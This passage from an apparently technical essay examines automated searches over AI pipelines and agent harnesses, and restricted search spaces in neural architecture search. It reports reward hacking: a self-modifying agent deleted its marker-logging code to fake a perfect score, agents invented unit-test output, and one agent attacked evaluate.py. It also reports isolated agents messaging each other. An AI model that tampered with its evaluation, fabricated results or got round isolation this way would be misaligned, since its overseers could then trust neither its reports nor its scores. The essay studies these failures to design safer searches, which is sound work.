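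The *Custom* operator greatly weakens the whitelist. Six operators and at most four steps give the 1,554 chains counted earlier. Adding *Custom* as a seventh raises that to 2,800, but it accepts any instruction, so the number of pipelines is again practically unlimited. Zhang and colleagues also ran AFlow on GSM8K without the six ready-made operators, and it scored 93.1 percent, compared with 93.5 when it had them. A single call scores 92.7, so the benchmark can barely distinguish the two. The structure of the result is more informative, because AFlow built something like an ensemble without the *Ensemble* operator. A Python loop can collect several answers, and a *Custom* step can ask the model to compare them. Removing an operator from the list therefore doesn't exclude what it does, as long as *Custom* and free code remain.

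Some of the limits on AFlow's optimizer are also only hints. The prompt for generating new pipelines includes a limit of 10 on graph complexity and a suggestion to consider for-loops and while-loops. If no program counts the steps afterwards, the limit is no more enforced than a DSPy type hint.

### Operators that a model writes

Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *A²Flow* that AFlow's operators transfer poorly to new kinds of task because a person has to craft them for each one. A²Flow instead learns its operators from solved examples in three stages.

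1. A language model turns each solved example into a small program whose steps are operators. For competition mathematics, this produced narrow operators such as *FactorFinder* and *MoneyRoundingOperator*.
2. The model groups operators that do similar work and drops those it considers unnecessary. For mathematics, this left six, including *ProblemAnalyzer* and *SolutionValidator*.
3. The model merges these further along six parallel lines of reasoning, with three rounds in each, and then combines the results. Mathematics ended up with *Analyzer*, *Processor* and *Validator*.

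A Python interpreter checks that the code for the operators runs, and AFlow's tree search then uses them in place of the handmade ones.

The final lists have only three or four operators for each benchmark, but each operator covers more than a handmade one. *Processor* is instructed to "process, transform and compute solutions", which describes almost any step in solving a problem. The template for writing operators also lets the model attach a tool to an operator. The design space is therefore wider in the sense that matters for safety, and a language model wrote the whitelist that was supposed to limit it. A builder can restore the limit with little effort by reading the three or four operators before the tree search starts and removing any unwanted tools.

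In ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent completes tasks such as moving objects, A²Flow learned the operators *Planner*, *Executor* and *Validator*. The first two closely resemble the pair that Drexler's readers worried about. Neither came from a person's list, and the search combined them. Its best pipeline also revised the plan using the executor's feedback, at most twice. It solved 11 of 33 validation tasks, while the executor alone solved seven. With so few tasks, the gain is only suggestive.

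A²Flow also gives each operator the outputs of all earlier operators, whereas AFlow, according to Zhao and colleagues, passes on only the previous step's output. In a chain of five steps that each write 500 tokens, the last step then receives up to 2,000 tokens from earlier steps instead of 500. If a typed interface lets *check* return only one of four labels, but the next module also receives everything *draft* wrote, the label no longer limits the information that reaches that module.

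A²Flow's gain in accuracy over AFlow seems to come from its shared memory, which gives each operator the whole history. On competition mathematics, AFlow scored 56.2 percent with handmade operators. A²Flow, which learns its operators, scored 58.5 percent with the memory and 53.9 percent without it. Removing the memory to keep the interfaces narrow would probably reduce performance.

### MermaidFlow and what "safe" means there

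AFlow checks a pipeline mainly by running it. *MermaidFlow* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead has the optimizer first write the pipeline in Mermaid, a text language for diagrams, so that a program can inspect the diagram.

MermaidFlow has six node types. *Interface* nodes mark where the problem enters and the answer leaves. *Custom* nodes call a model with a role and a prompt, and *ScEnsemble* nodes combine several answers. *Programmer* nodes, which write and run code, appear only in mathematics pipelines, while *CustomCodeGenerate* and *Test* nodes appear only in programming pipelines. Each node type has declared input and output types, and arrows show what passes between nodes.

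The optimizer changes a graph with six kinds of edit:

| Edit | What it does | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Node substitution | Changes a node's attributes, such as its prompt | The node keeps its type |
| Node addition | Inserts a node between two connected nodes | Its input and output types match its new neighbours |
| Edge rewiring | Moves one end of an arrow to another node | The types at the two ends match |
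| Node deletion | Removes a node from the middle of a chain | The nodes on either side can connect directly |
| Subgraph mutation | Replaces part of the graph | The new part has the same outer input and output types |
| Crossover | Swaps parts between two graphs at a node they share | The result keeps the types and interfaces |

In one case, crossover joined a pipeline that tested its code to another with a more varied ensemble.

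Zheng and colleagues state as a lemma that applying any of these edits to a well-formed graph gives another well-formed graph. By induction, a search that starts from a well-formed graph and makes only these edits never produces an ill-formed graph, however many rounds it runs. This property is attractive for a restricted design space because the builder would need to check only the starting graph and the rules.

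The type conditions alone don't guarantee that an edit leaves the graph well formed. If A and B both read and write text in the chain *problem* → A → B → *return*, the rewiring rule lets the optimizer redirect the arrow from B to *return* so that it points to A, since the types match. The new graph has a loop and no route to the exit. The lemma holds only if a valid edit is defined as one whose result is well formed, which makes the lemma true by definition.

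In practice a checker does the work, because a language model writes the new graphs and sometimes breaks the rules. The checker runs Mermaid's own compiler to catch errors of syntax, and it applies five structural tests:

- The graph has an entry node and an exit node.
- Every node has a path from the entry and a path to the exit.
- The entry and exit nodes have the *Interface* type.
- Every node has a type on the approved list.
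- Every *ScEnsemble* node has at least two inputs.

The whitelist of node types is therefore enforced by a program, unlike AFlow's cap on complexity. Zheng and colleagues say that their construction excludes cyclic graphs, but none of the five tests checks for a cycle. If A leads to B, and B leads both to the exit and back to A, every node still lies on a path from entry to exit, and Mermaid can draw the loop. The tests also don't compare output types with input types. Both gaps would take only a few lines of code to close, so they are flaws in this checker, not in typed graphs in general.

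Two other steps limit the guarantee. When a graph fails, the model tries again, but in the published pseudocode the procedure returns the latest graph after a set number of tries, even if it still fails. This makes the check a Suggest, while excluding invalid graphs requires an Assert. GPT-4o mini then translates the graph into the Python program that runs. A crash reveals a bad translation, but an extra loop or a missing *check* may go unnoticed if the program still runs, and the search will keep that program if it scores well.

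In MermaidFlow, a graph is "safe" if it has an entry and an exit, uses approved node types and connects them properly. A safe graph can still behave harmfully, since it can pass all five tests even if a *Custom* node's prompt tells the model to promise every customer a refund. Formally verifying what such a node does would be much harder than checking how it connects to others.

On performance, the typed graph did well. With GPT-4o mini as both optimizer and worker, Zheng and colleagues report these scores:

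| Benchmark | Single call | AFlow | MermaidFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.57 | 90.11 | 92.39 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 46.29 | 52.81 | 55.42 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 87.49 | 90.08 | 92.87 |
| MBPP (programming) | 70.29 | 81.67 | 82.31 |
| Average | 72.91 | 78.67 | 80.75 |

MermaidFlow had the highest average of the methods compared in its paper. The paper attributes this to wasted effort in AFlow, where only about half of the new pipelines ran, compared with over 90 percent in MermaidFlow.

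Part of MermaidFlow's advantage over AFlow may come from the weak optimizer model in Zheng and colleagues' tests, where MermaidFlow scored 7.8 points above a single call and AFlow scored 5.8 above. When Zhang and colleagues used a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to propose AFlow's changes, AFlow averaged 82.0 on the same four benchmarks, 6.9 points above a single call in their own tests. The comparison is rough because the two groups measured different scores even for the single call. It suggests that a typed graph doesn't reduce accuracy on tasks like these and helps most when the model proposing changes often writes broken code.

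### Tools and their combinations

A whitelist of tools limits each action a pipeline can take, but not what a series of actions can achieve. *WirelessAgent++* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026), which automates the design of pipelines for managing wireless networks, shows this with harmless tools. Its design space contains only programs built from a closed list of typed operators and four main tools. One tool looks up formulas, one calculates, one estimates the signal quality at a given place, and one predicts where a moving user will be next. No single tool forecasts a moving user's signal quality, but a pipeline can do so by predicting the user's next position and then estimating the signal quality there.

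One of the listed operators, *ToolAgent*, makes such combinations easy. A model picks a tool, reads the result, adds it to a history and picks again, up to a fixed number of steps. A diagram of the pipeline shows *ToolAgent* as one box with one input and one output, but the box contains a loop and a memory. A whitelist that includes *ToolAgent* therefore permits both, even if the layout around it has neither. Four tools and ten steps allow over a million possible sequences of calls, not counting differences in what the model passes to each tool.

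This loop is harmless because its tools only look things up or compute results, and none changes anything outside the run. Once the optimizer had found a good order of calls, it often removed the loop by replacing *ToolAgent* with *CodeLevel*, an operator that calls a tool directly without a model, costs almost nothing and is deterministic. Selection by score can therefore favour the more restricted design when the task has a fixed solution, but it may not when the task presents new obstacles.

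In the company's help desk, the order database and email are each reasonable tools for *draft*, but a pipeline that can use both can send one customer's address to another. To prevent this, the builder has to restrict the combination, for instance by splitting the tools between two modules. A *lookup* module reads the database and returns "shipped", "delayed", "cancelled" or "unknown", and *draft* sends email but has no access to the database. If a parser enforces the four labels, each call passes at most 2 bits about an order to *draft*. Narrow types are most useful where a pipeline connects private data to an outside channel.

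Three common tools can bring back loops and memory that the layout forbids.

A code runner can repeat steps even if the graph has no cycle, because the code it runs can contain a loop. In AFlow's published code, *Programmer* makes up to three attempts, each with a time limit of 180 seconds. The Python function that runs the program does not stop it from opening files or connecting to the network, so a sandbox has to do that. If the program can reach a model over the network, it can call that model repeatedly, so a single node in the graph can contain any number of modules that aren't on the whitelist.

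A writable file gives the pipeline memory. If *draft* can save notes to a file that *retrieve* can read, *draft* can affect how the pipeline handles the next customer, even though the layout has no arrow from *draft* to *retrieve* and starts each case afresh. A one-megabyte file holds 8 million bits, four million times as much as a field that takes one of four labels.

Web access can also open a channel between modules through storage that the builder doesn't control, if one module can post to a page and another can read it. Even a module that can only read takes in text written by strangers, which may contain instructions, and sends text out with every search query.

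### The layout on paper and the actual flow

To compare the declared layout with the actual flow of information, a builder can list the places each module A can write to, W(A), and read from, R(A). These places include the fields between modules, files, databases, web pages and shared histories. Information can flow from A to B whenever W(A) and R(B) have a place in common. The pipeline is free of loops only if the graph of these flows, including flows from one run to the next, has no cycle.

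The declared flows in the company's pipeline are *retrieve* → *draft* → *check*, plus one that returns rejected answers to *draft*. Suppose the builder removes the return path to rule out loops, but also adds a notes file that *draft* can write and all three modules can read. The file adds a flow from *draft* to *retrieve*, which creates a loop from one customer to the next, and a second flow from *draft* to *check*, which bypasses the answer field's type. A checker that reads only the declared graph would not find the loop.

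Components can be much less separate than they are declared to be. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had been exchanging messages, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another.

The builder can close the gap in the company's pipeline by giving each module its own storage, wiping that storage after every customer and making shared files read-only. Each step removes a useful capability. If storage is wiped after every customer, for example, the pipeline can't keep a record that a help page is out of date. If keeping that record would raise the score, the builder will face pressure to put the file back.

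## What happens when the search may rewrite the whole system?

A fixed layout, a whitelist and a typed field each prevent the optimizer from changing some part of the pipeline. Other searches restrict almost nothing, so the optimizer may write any program that calls a model, and in one case the agent edits the code it runs on. Comparing these searches with restricted ones shows what an optimizer does with the extra freedom and how much accuracy that freedom adds.

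### A model that writes agents

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) introduced ADAS, whose search Zhu and colleagues found slow to converge. In ADAS, a language model called the meta agent writes other agents as Python code. The researchers supply a framework of fewer than 100 lines, with functions for calling a model and formatting prompts. The meta agent writes a single function, "forward", which receives a task and returns an answer. The meta agent decides everything in between, including how many model calls to make, what to put in each prompt and where to loop. Python can express any computation, so in theory this design space contains every possible pipeline.

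The search repeats a short cycle.

1. Start an archive of known designs, such as a loop in which a model criticizes and revises its own answer.
2. Show the archive to the meta agent, which describes a new idea and writes a "forward" function for it. The meta agent then reviews its design twice to make sure it is new.
3. Run the new agent on validation tasks. If the code fails, the meta agent repairs it, up to five times.
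4. Add the agent and its score to the archive, and return to step 2.

Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write whole agents to solve small ARC puzzles, with GPT-3.5 running inside them. In the third of 25 rounds, GPT-4 wrote a design that drafts several answers, refines them and combines the best, and later designs tended to reuse it. The best agent had an elaborate feedback step that combined ideas that first appeared in rounds 5, 11 and 12. Those ideas did not score well at first. A search that kept only the top-scoring designs might have dropped them, so keeping an archive of earlier designs made more of the design space reachable.

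Keeping low-scoring designs available to the search also matters for goal-pursuing configurations. A memory module that adds nothing in round 5 is still available in round 20, when another design might combine it with a planner. Inspecting only the high-scoring designs would miss that module.

The agents that the search found beat the best hand-designed ones by 13.6 points on a reading test and 14.4 on multilingual maths. Hu and colleagues also count readable code as a safety advantage, since a person can usually follow a program and debug it. But the search runs each candidate as soon as the meta agent has written it, so hundreds of programs may have run before a person who reads only the winner sees any code. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, warn that systems produced by an automated loop are hard to audit or control before deployment.

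### An agent that edits its own code

In ADAS, the meta agent designs other agents but never rewrites itself. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, 2025) removes that separation. The search starts with one coding agent that can run shell commands and edit files. In each round, it picks an agent from an archive, shows it records of its own work on coding tasks and has it change its own code. The new version attempts the benchmark tasks and joins the archive if it still runs and can still edit code. Since changing its own code is also a coding task, an agent that becomes a better programmer should make better changes to itself. Over 80 rounds, the score on a subset of SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, rose from 20 to 50 percent.

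The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that may rewrite itself only after proving that the change will help. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, point out that the new systems drop the proof requirement and rely on test scores instead.

The agents could change their prompts, tools and control flow, but not the underlying language model, the archive, the rule for choosing which agent to modify next, or the benchmark. These fixed parts did not prevent one variant from gaming its score. The developers had noticed that agents sometimes falsely claimed to have run unit tests and even invented the output. They set up a search to fix this, in which tools printed special markers when they ran and a scoring function used the markers to detect invented results. One variant got a perfect score by removing the code that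 logged the markers, despite instructions not to.

The variant changed the evidence that the scoring function relied on, which the variant's own editable code produced, and left the function itself alone. A builder who prevents the optimizer from editing the scorer therefore also has to check whether it can edit the code that writes the records the scorer reads. If the company in the earlier example scores its pipeline on complaints, and *draft* writes the complaint log, the optimizer can improve the score by changing what *draft* logs.

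### Everything editable except the scorer

A harness is everything around a model that makes it an agent, including its prompts, tools, control loop, checks and the code that coordinates them. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) lets a search rewrite nearly all of it. The only fixed part is a small interface through which the evaluator starts the agent and gives it a task. The first version of the harness can read and write files and run commands, and the search can replace any of that code, even the part that calls the model.

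The search aims for code that both works and is secure. In SecRepoBench, one of two main benchmarks, the agent fills in a missing stretch of code in a real C or C++ project. Unit tests check whether the code works, and a known exploit checks whether it is secure. A task counts as solved only if the same code passes both checks. The search uses 30 tasks, and the researchers hold back 60 more, half with crash types that appear in the search tasks and half with crash types that do not.

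To stop one goal from improving at the other's expense, the search keeps several harnesses, each the best so far for a different weighting of the two goals. It ranks harness H for a given weighting by

g(H) = maxⱼ λⱼ · |zⱼ − fⱼ(H)|,

where fⱼ(H) is the harness's score on goal j, zⱼ is the best score any harness has reached on that goal, and λⱼ is the goal's weight. Lower is better. Suppose the best scores so far are 80 for function and 75 for security, with equal weights. A harness that scores 80 and 60 has a worst weighted shortfall of 7.5. One that scores 68 and 70 has a worst shortfall of 6 and wins, although its total is lower.

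The design space S is huge, but each edit is narrow. A model first diagnoses the failures and chooses whether to change tools, skills (written procedures and prompts) or control logic. It may write only to the folders for that kind of edit, and a program reverts any change elsewhere. Further checks run before scoring, including one that confirms every self-test in the old version still exists in the new one, because the easiest way to get past a failing test is to delete it. These rules restrict the search algorithm A but don't shrink S, since a series of narrow edits can still change almost the whole harness.

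These are the percentages of tasks on which the code both worked and was secure:

| Harness | Search tasks | Held back, familiar crash types | Held back, unfamiliar crash types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unevolved | 46.7 | 50.0 | 36.7 |
| Meta-harness (rewrites the harness as one block) | 53.3 | 56.7 | 43.3 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 60.0 | 53.3 | 33.3 |
| Harmony Harness | 76.7 | 86.7 | 66.7 |

Yu and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine from its released code, with both goals combined in one score. It beat the unevolved harness on the search tasks but did slightly worse on unfamiliar crash types, by about one task in 30. Its security score alone rose by 20 points on the search tasks but did not rise on the unfamiliar ones, because the evolved code guessed the type of bug. One variant treated every task as an out-of-bounds read in text-decoding code, and another always assumed an out-of-bounds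 write. The search kept these variants because their guesses were right often enough on the search tasks.

Harmony Harness has a step called *generalize* that looks for such hard-coded facts and moves or replaces them. Yu and colleagues saw no variants of this kind in their own runs and credit *generalize*, but their direct test of it used six tasks, and each gain was one more task solved.

### Two ways to a perfect score

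Yu and colleagues also tried a version of the search that read the grader's raw error output and accepted any new harness that didn't lower the share of working code. It scored 100 percent for both function and security on the search tasks. When the researchers inspected the code the winning harness wrote, they found that it was not secure.

The usual protections were in place. Every evaluation ran in an isolated container with no access to the network, the solutions or the held-back tasks, and the system restored the scoring files after every edit. The fault therefore lay in what the search learned from the grader and in how it chose which versions to keep. Yu and colleagues blame the acceptance rule, which used scores from the same tasks the search was trying to improve on. They changed the feedback and the rule together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. They also don't explain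 in detail how insecure code passed. Each security test runs a known exploit, so one likely explanation is that the code blocked that particular attack without fixing the underlying weakness. Agrawal and colleagues found that detailed feedback speeds up a search, but it can also help the search find flaws in the score faster.

For the second experiment, the researchers removed the container and stopped restoring protected files. The agent immediately targeted *evaluate.py*, the program that computes the score, and the run then reported 100 percent on everything. The researchers add that the Meta-harness code does not protect these files, so users have to protect them by other means.

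Comparing what each system leaves open with what it fixes shows how much depends on the second list:

| System | What the search may edit | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | The "forward" function | The framework, the meta agent's instructions, the archive procedure, the tasks and the score |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own code, including its editing tools | The model, the archive, the choice of parents and the benchmark |
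| Harmony Harness | Prompts, tools, skills, control flow and the code that calls the model | The entry point, the search procedure, the task definitions, the tests and the evaluator |

Harmony Harness already had an enormous editable region, and its results held up on tasks the search had never seen. Once the surrounding files were also editable, including *evaluate.py*, the score became worthless. Which files are off-limits can therefore matter more than the size of the editable region.

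A very narrow space can have the same flaw. Suppose the company fixes its three modules and lets the optimizer edit only their instructions, but scores each version by the share of answers that *check* releases. The instruction for *check* is then part of the scorer, so the optimizer can get a perfect score by telling *check* to approve everything. Read access can cause a similar problem. If the 50 good answers are in a folder that *retrieve* searches, the pipeline can copy them.

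Protecting the scorer prevents the search from tampering with the scores, but it doesn't make the pipeline safe. An open-ended search can still find a harness that passes every test and misuses a permission that no test covers. Restricting the tools would rule that out.

### When a safeguard becomes something to optimize

Lin and colleagues argue that a safeguard inside the editable region becomes one more thing for the search to improve or discard. They describe a self-modifying system at step t by its state Wₜ, which contains the graph of modules, the rules for messages between them, the objectives and limits on change, and Aₜ, the procedure that makes the changes. One round is

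Wₜ₊₁ = Aₜ(Wₜ, φₜ, rₜ),

where φₜ is the score and rₜ is the raw feedback. Because Aₜ is itself part of Wₜ, a round can change how all later rounds work. Lin and colleagues call the loss of this boundary the *optimizer-optimizee collapse*. Ordinary security assumes that the thing under control can't rewrite the controls, and here it can.

The collapse can result from ordinary score maximization, without any attempt by a model to escape control. Suppose *draft* answers 40 of the 50 sample questions correctly. *Check* stops six of the ten wrong answers but also blocks three correct ones. If the score counts correct answers sent, the pipeline scores 37 with *check* and 40 without it. An optimizer that is allowed to delete modules will delete *check*, and customers will receive ten wrong answers instead of four.

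The result changes if the score subtracts a penalty p for each wrong answer sent. The pipeline then scores 37 − 4p with *check* and 40 − 10p without it, so the search keeps *check* whenever p is greater than 0.5. The argument is therefore weaker than its name suggests. Selection removes a safeguard when it lowers the overall score, and a builder can change that by scoring the harm the safeguard prevents. But safeguards against rare harms are still the most at risk, because many of those harms won't show up in 50 sample questions, and the safeguards then add nothing to the score on most test sets.

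How a builder scores safety also matters. When Yu and colleagues accepted only harnesses that met a fixed security threshold, security on the search tasks reached 60.0 percent, compared with 56.7 percent for the unevolved harness, a difference of one task in 30. They explain that once a harness clears the threshold, the search does not reward further security improvements. With the ranking rule above and the same kinds of edit, security reached 93.3 percent.

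Lin and colleagues also warn that a check can erode slowly, with each version weakening it too little to notice. If a check catches 10% fewer problems with each new version, after ten versions it catches about a third as many as it did originally. A reviewer therefore has to compare the latest version with the original as well as with the one before it.

This claim rests on an argument rather than an experiment. The variant that removed its own markers is a real case of the pattern, but it is one variant in one search. The authors also say the collapse is strongest in the Darwin Gödel Machine and similar systems, where the agent edits its own editing code, and weaker in ADAS and AFlow, where the designers control the outer loop. Harmony Harness belongs with the weaker cases because its search procedure is outside the harness it edits.

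The company could protect *check* by running it as a separate program that the optimizer can't change and that every answer has to pass through. The optimizer could still tune *draft* to write answers that *check* happens to approve, which is the problem Wahi described with a scoring model. Mistakes in *check* would also remain until a person corrected them.

### What the extra freedom buys

If open searches were much more accurate, builders would have a strong reason to accept these risks. *HierFlow* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares searches that represent pipelines in different ways. All the searches used GPT-4o mini, and their scores are averages over five benchmarks of question answering, mathematics and programming.

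| Method | What it searches | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | Python code | 69.71 |
| Single call | Nothing | 72.17 |
| Flow | Topology only | 74.27 |
| AutoFlow | Pipelines described in ordinary language | 74.67 |
| DyFlow | Handcrafted building blocks | 76.65 |
| AFlow | Python code, helped by ready-made operators | 76.96 |
| MaAS | Handcrafted building blocks | 77.42 |
| HierFlow | Topology, then code for each subtask | 78.74 |

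The most open search did worse than a single call to the model, and the best method with one representation used handcrafted parts. The table doesn't isolate the effect of the design space, because the methods differ in other ways. MaAS and DyFlow train on data beforehand and choose a pipeline for each question, while ADAS chooses one pipeline per benchmark. The half-point difference between AFlow and MaAS is also too small to mean much.

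HierFlow includes a cleaner test. On competition mathematics, the full method solved 53.7 percent of problems at 2 cents each. Searching code directly, without the topology level, solved 51.2 percent at 3.6 cents each. Searching only the topology, and not the code for each step, cost 0.6 cents per problem and solved 48.8 percent, barely more than the 47.3 percent from a single call. Searching code helped most when a plan had first divided the problem into smaller pieces.

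These results are hard to reconcile with ADAS's original gains. The archive of earlier designs may be part of the explanation. El and colleagues varied how much of it the meta agent saw. Averaged over four benchmarks, the final agents scored 52.2 on test questions when the meta agent saw every earlier design (as in ADAS), 55.9 when it saw only the starting designs, and 55.2 when it saw the seven best so far. The best starting design scored 49.0. The agents the meta agent designed also tended to succeed on the same questions, so searching a space that contains every possible program does not guarantee much variety in the results.

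Cost is also a problem. El and colleagues calculated how many questions an automatically designed agent must answer before its cost per correct answer falls below that of a standard agent. On two benchmarks, it took about 15,000 questions. On the other two, the gain never made up for the cost of the search.

Open searches look better with newer models and harder tasks. For example, *optimize_anything* made a large gain on ARC puzzles by rewriting an agent's source code. Harmony Harness also comes close to measuring the effect of a restriction directly. On its 60 held-out tasks, searches without per-task planning solved 58.3 percent when they could edit tools, skills and logic, and 48.3 percent, or about six fewer tasks, when they couldn't edit tools. They solved 40.0 percent when they could edit only tools. But rewriting the harness as a single block lowered the score to 35.0 percent, below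 the unevolved harness's 43.3 percent.

Harmony Harness also compares layouts that change from task to task with a fixed one. With the orchestrator on, a model plans a separate graph of steps for each task. With it off, the same evolved harness always runs the same five steps in order. On the 28 search tasks from BaxBench, a benchmark for writing secure web applications, the share of working code was 75.0 percent with planning and 71.4 percent without, a difference of only one task. The gap in code that both works and is secure was 10.7 points, or three tasks, and planning used 8 percent more tokens. SecRepoBench gives better evidence, since adding the planner there raised the score on the 60 held-back tasks from 58.3 to 76.7 percent, or about 11 tasks.

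The planner can arrange steps from a registered menu but can't change the steps themselves, and it produced only seven different graphs for the 28 BaxBench tasks. As with GEPA's instructions, a builder could review the steps first and let the planner combine only the approved ones. The layout would still adapt to each task, but the set of steps would be fixed.

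## What did neural architecture search learn from narrow search spaces?

Researchers in neural architecture search (NAS), the automated search for the layout of a neural network, were limiting their searches to arrangements of approved parts years before anyone built a pipeline optimizer.

A network that recognizes images passes each picture through many layers of simple operations. Its architecture is the choice of operations and the connections between them, and training sets the weights, the numbers that the operations use. A neural architecture search (NAS) program proposes architectures, trains them and scores them on images held out of training. The formulation from pipeline search applies unchanged: S is the set of architectures the program may return, J is the accuracy after training, and A is the search. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) likewise defines the search space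 by what a method could discover in principle.

### Designing a cell instead of a network

Early searches designed whole networks and needed enormous amounts of computation. One used 800 graphics processors (GPUs) for 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues observed that the best hand-designed image networks repeat a few small patterns. They therefore fixed the overall layout by hand, as a stack of cells with the same structure but separate weights, and searched only for the cell's design.

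Their space, called NASNet, has two kinds of cell: a normal cell, which keeps the size of the image, and a reduction cell, which halves its height and width. Each cell consists of five blocks, and for each block the search makes five choices:

1. an input, which can be the output of either of the two preceding cells or of an earlier block;
2. a second input from the same options;
3. an operation to apply to the first input;
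4. an operation to apply to the second;
5. a way to combine the two results, either by adding them or by joining them side by side.

Most of the 13 operations on the list are convolutions, which replace each point of the image with a weighted sum of the points around it. Others are pooling operations, which take the largest or average value in a neighbourhood, and one copies its input unchanged. The search makes 50 choices in total, however deep the final network is.

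With this space, the search took 500 GPUs four days, or 2,000 GPU-days, and Zoph and colleagues put the speed-up at about sevenfold. They ran it on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes, then stacked more copies of the winning cells to classify the much larger photographs of ImageNet. The resulting network reached 82.7 percent accuracy, 1.2 percentage points more than the best published network designed by people.

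Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, made the space smaller again. A DARTS cell has two inputs and four internal points, and each point adds up the results of two operations on earlier points. The first internal point can only use the two inputs. The second chooses two sources out of three, the third two out of four, and the fourth two out of five, which gives 1, 3, 6 and 10 possible pairs. Each of the eight connections then takes one of seven operations, so the number of possible cells is

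1 × 3 × 6 × 10 × 7⁸ ≈ 1.04 billion.

A normal cell and a reduction cell together allow about 10^18 architectures. The final network for CIFAR-10 has 20 cells, and designing each one separately would allow about 10^180.

DARTS also searches in an unusual way. Instead of training architectures one by one, it trains a single large network in which every connection applies all the operations at once and mixes their results. The share of operation o in the mixture on a connection is

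exp(α_o) / Σ exp(α_o′),

where the sum runs over all the operations on the list and the α values are adjustable numbers. The program alternates between adjusting the weights on one half of the training images and adjusting the α values on the other half. At the end it keeps the strongest operations, throws the rest away and trains the resulting network from scratch. The search took four GPU-days and produced a network with a test error of 2.76 percent. The comparable NASNet network had an error of 2.65 percent after a search 500 times as expensive.

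### How well random search does

If a hand-designed space is already full of good architectures, a sophisticated search can improve little on random search. Earlier papers had compared their methods with random search, but with only a few random samples. The DARTS paper used 24 random architectures on CIFAR-10, and the paper on ENAS, another architecture search method, used one.

In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) tested two versions of random search in the same space as DARTS, with about as much computing time.

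- With early stopping, the program draws random architectures and trains each for one epoch, which is a single pass through the data. The best quarter get four times as much training, the best quarter of those get four times as much again, and so on up to 300 epochs. On CIFAR-10 the program tried more than 700 architectures in nine GPU-days.
- With weight sharing, the program trains one large network that contains every architecture in the space. For each small batch of data, it draws an architecture at random and updates only the weights that this architecture uses. It then scores thousands of random architectures with the shared weights and retrains the best from scratch.

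They ran both versions on CIFAR-10 and on the Penn Treebank, a standard text collection for testing language models. The Penn Treebank score is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word. Lower scores are better in both columns.

| Search in the DARTS space | CIFAR-10 error (%) | Treebank perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Random search in the DARTS paper | 3.29 | 59.4 |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03 | 56.4 |
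| Random search with weight sharing | 2.85 | 55.5 |
| DARTS, as published | 2.76 | 55.7 |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78 | 55.9 |

Most of the advantage of DARTS over random search disappeared once random search had a fair budget. Random search with weight sharing even beat DARTS on text, but that win is fragile, because a second run with different random seeds reached only 56.5 and Li and Talwalkar had tuned the weight-sharing procedure through several settings. On CIFAR-10, six runs averaged 2.92, so DARTS kept a small lead on images. This suggests that the search in DARTS adds something, but much less than the original comparison implied. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 NAS papers from leading conferences and found that none had released everything needed to repeat its results exactly, so small differences between published methods deserve little trust.

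Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, set an even lower bar. They compared eight methods on five image datasets with the average random architecture from each method's own space, so the random side had no selection at all. The measure was the relative improvement

RI = 100 × (accuracy of the search − accuracy of random architectures) / accuracy of random architectures.

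In 13 of the 40 combinations of method and dataset, the search did worse than the average random architecture. The largest improvement was 2.87 percent.

Among 214 random architectures from the DARTS space trained on CIFAR-10, the worst reached 96.18 percent accuracy and the best 97.56. Replacing the list of operations with a deliberately poor one, which included 11 × 11 convolutions, lowered accuracy by only 0.18 points. Training the same architecture from a different random seed changed its accuracy by 0.13 points on average, enough to reorder the ranking. Changes to the training recipe made a difference of more than three points. Although the space contains 10^18 architectures, they evidently differ little in accuracy.

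In their survey *Neural Architecture Search*, White, Safari and colleagues (2022) accept this criticism of cell spaces and add that random search does well mainly in highly engineered spaces, where a high share of the architectures are strong. A more recent review, *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (Shukla, Sinha and Hamid, 2026), concludes that methods which treat the architecture and its weights as two nested optimization problems, as DARTS does, are generally more accurate and efficient than methods that sample architectures. This fits the earlier results, since one method can regularly beat another while both stay close to the average of randomly sampled architectures.

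The lesson for a pipeline builder is to run the random baseline. If random combinations of approved options score within a point of the optimizer's result, the builder can do without the optimizer. Random search also keeps the top scorer, so it can still return a version that exploits a flaw in the score, but it doesn't use feedback to get closer to the flaw in every round.

### When the search picks bad cells

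DARTS sometimes returns cells that hardly compute anything. In *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019), Zela, Elsken and colleagues built four small search spaces where this happens. Three are strict subspaces of the original DARTS space, so they should have been easier to search. In the fourth, the only choices are a useful convolution and an operation that replaces its input with random noise.

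The culprit in the first three is the skip connection, the operation that copies its input unchanged. It has no weights, so a cell made mostly of skip connections has little capacity to learn. Designers include it because a few skip connections make deep networks easier to train. These are the test errors on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs, for ordinary DARTS and for a version with an early-stopping rule that Zela and colleagues devised:

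| Operations allowed on each connection | DARTS (%) | DARTS with early stopping (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two, chosen beforehand by dropping the weakest | 4.66 | 3.05 |
| Convolution or skip | 4.42 | 3.41 |
| Convolution, skip or nothing | 4.12 | 3.71 |
| Convolution or noise | 6.95 | 4.17 |

In the first three spaces, DARTS chose skip connections for almost every connection. In the fourth, it chose noise on five of the eight connections in the normal cell, compared with an average of four if a coin toss had decided each one. The gains from early stopping show that all four spaces contained better cells. On a dataset of house-number photographs, early stopping cut the error in the first space from 9.88 to 2.80 percent.

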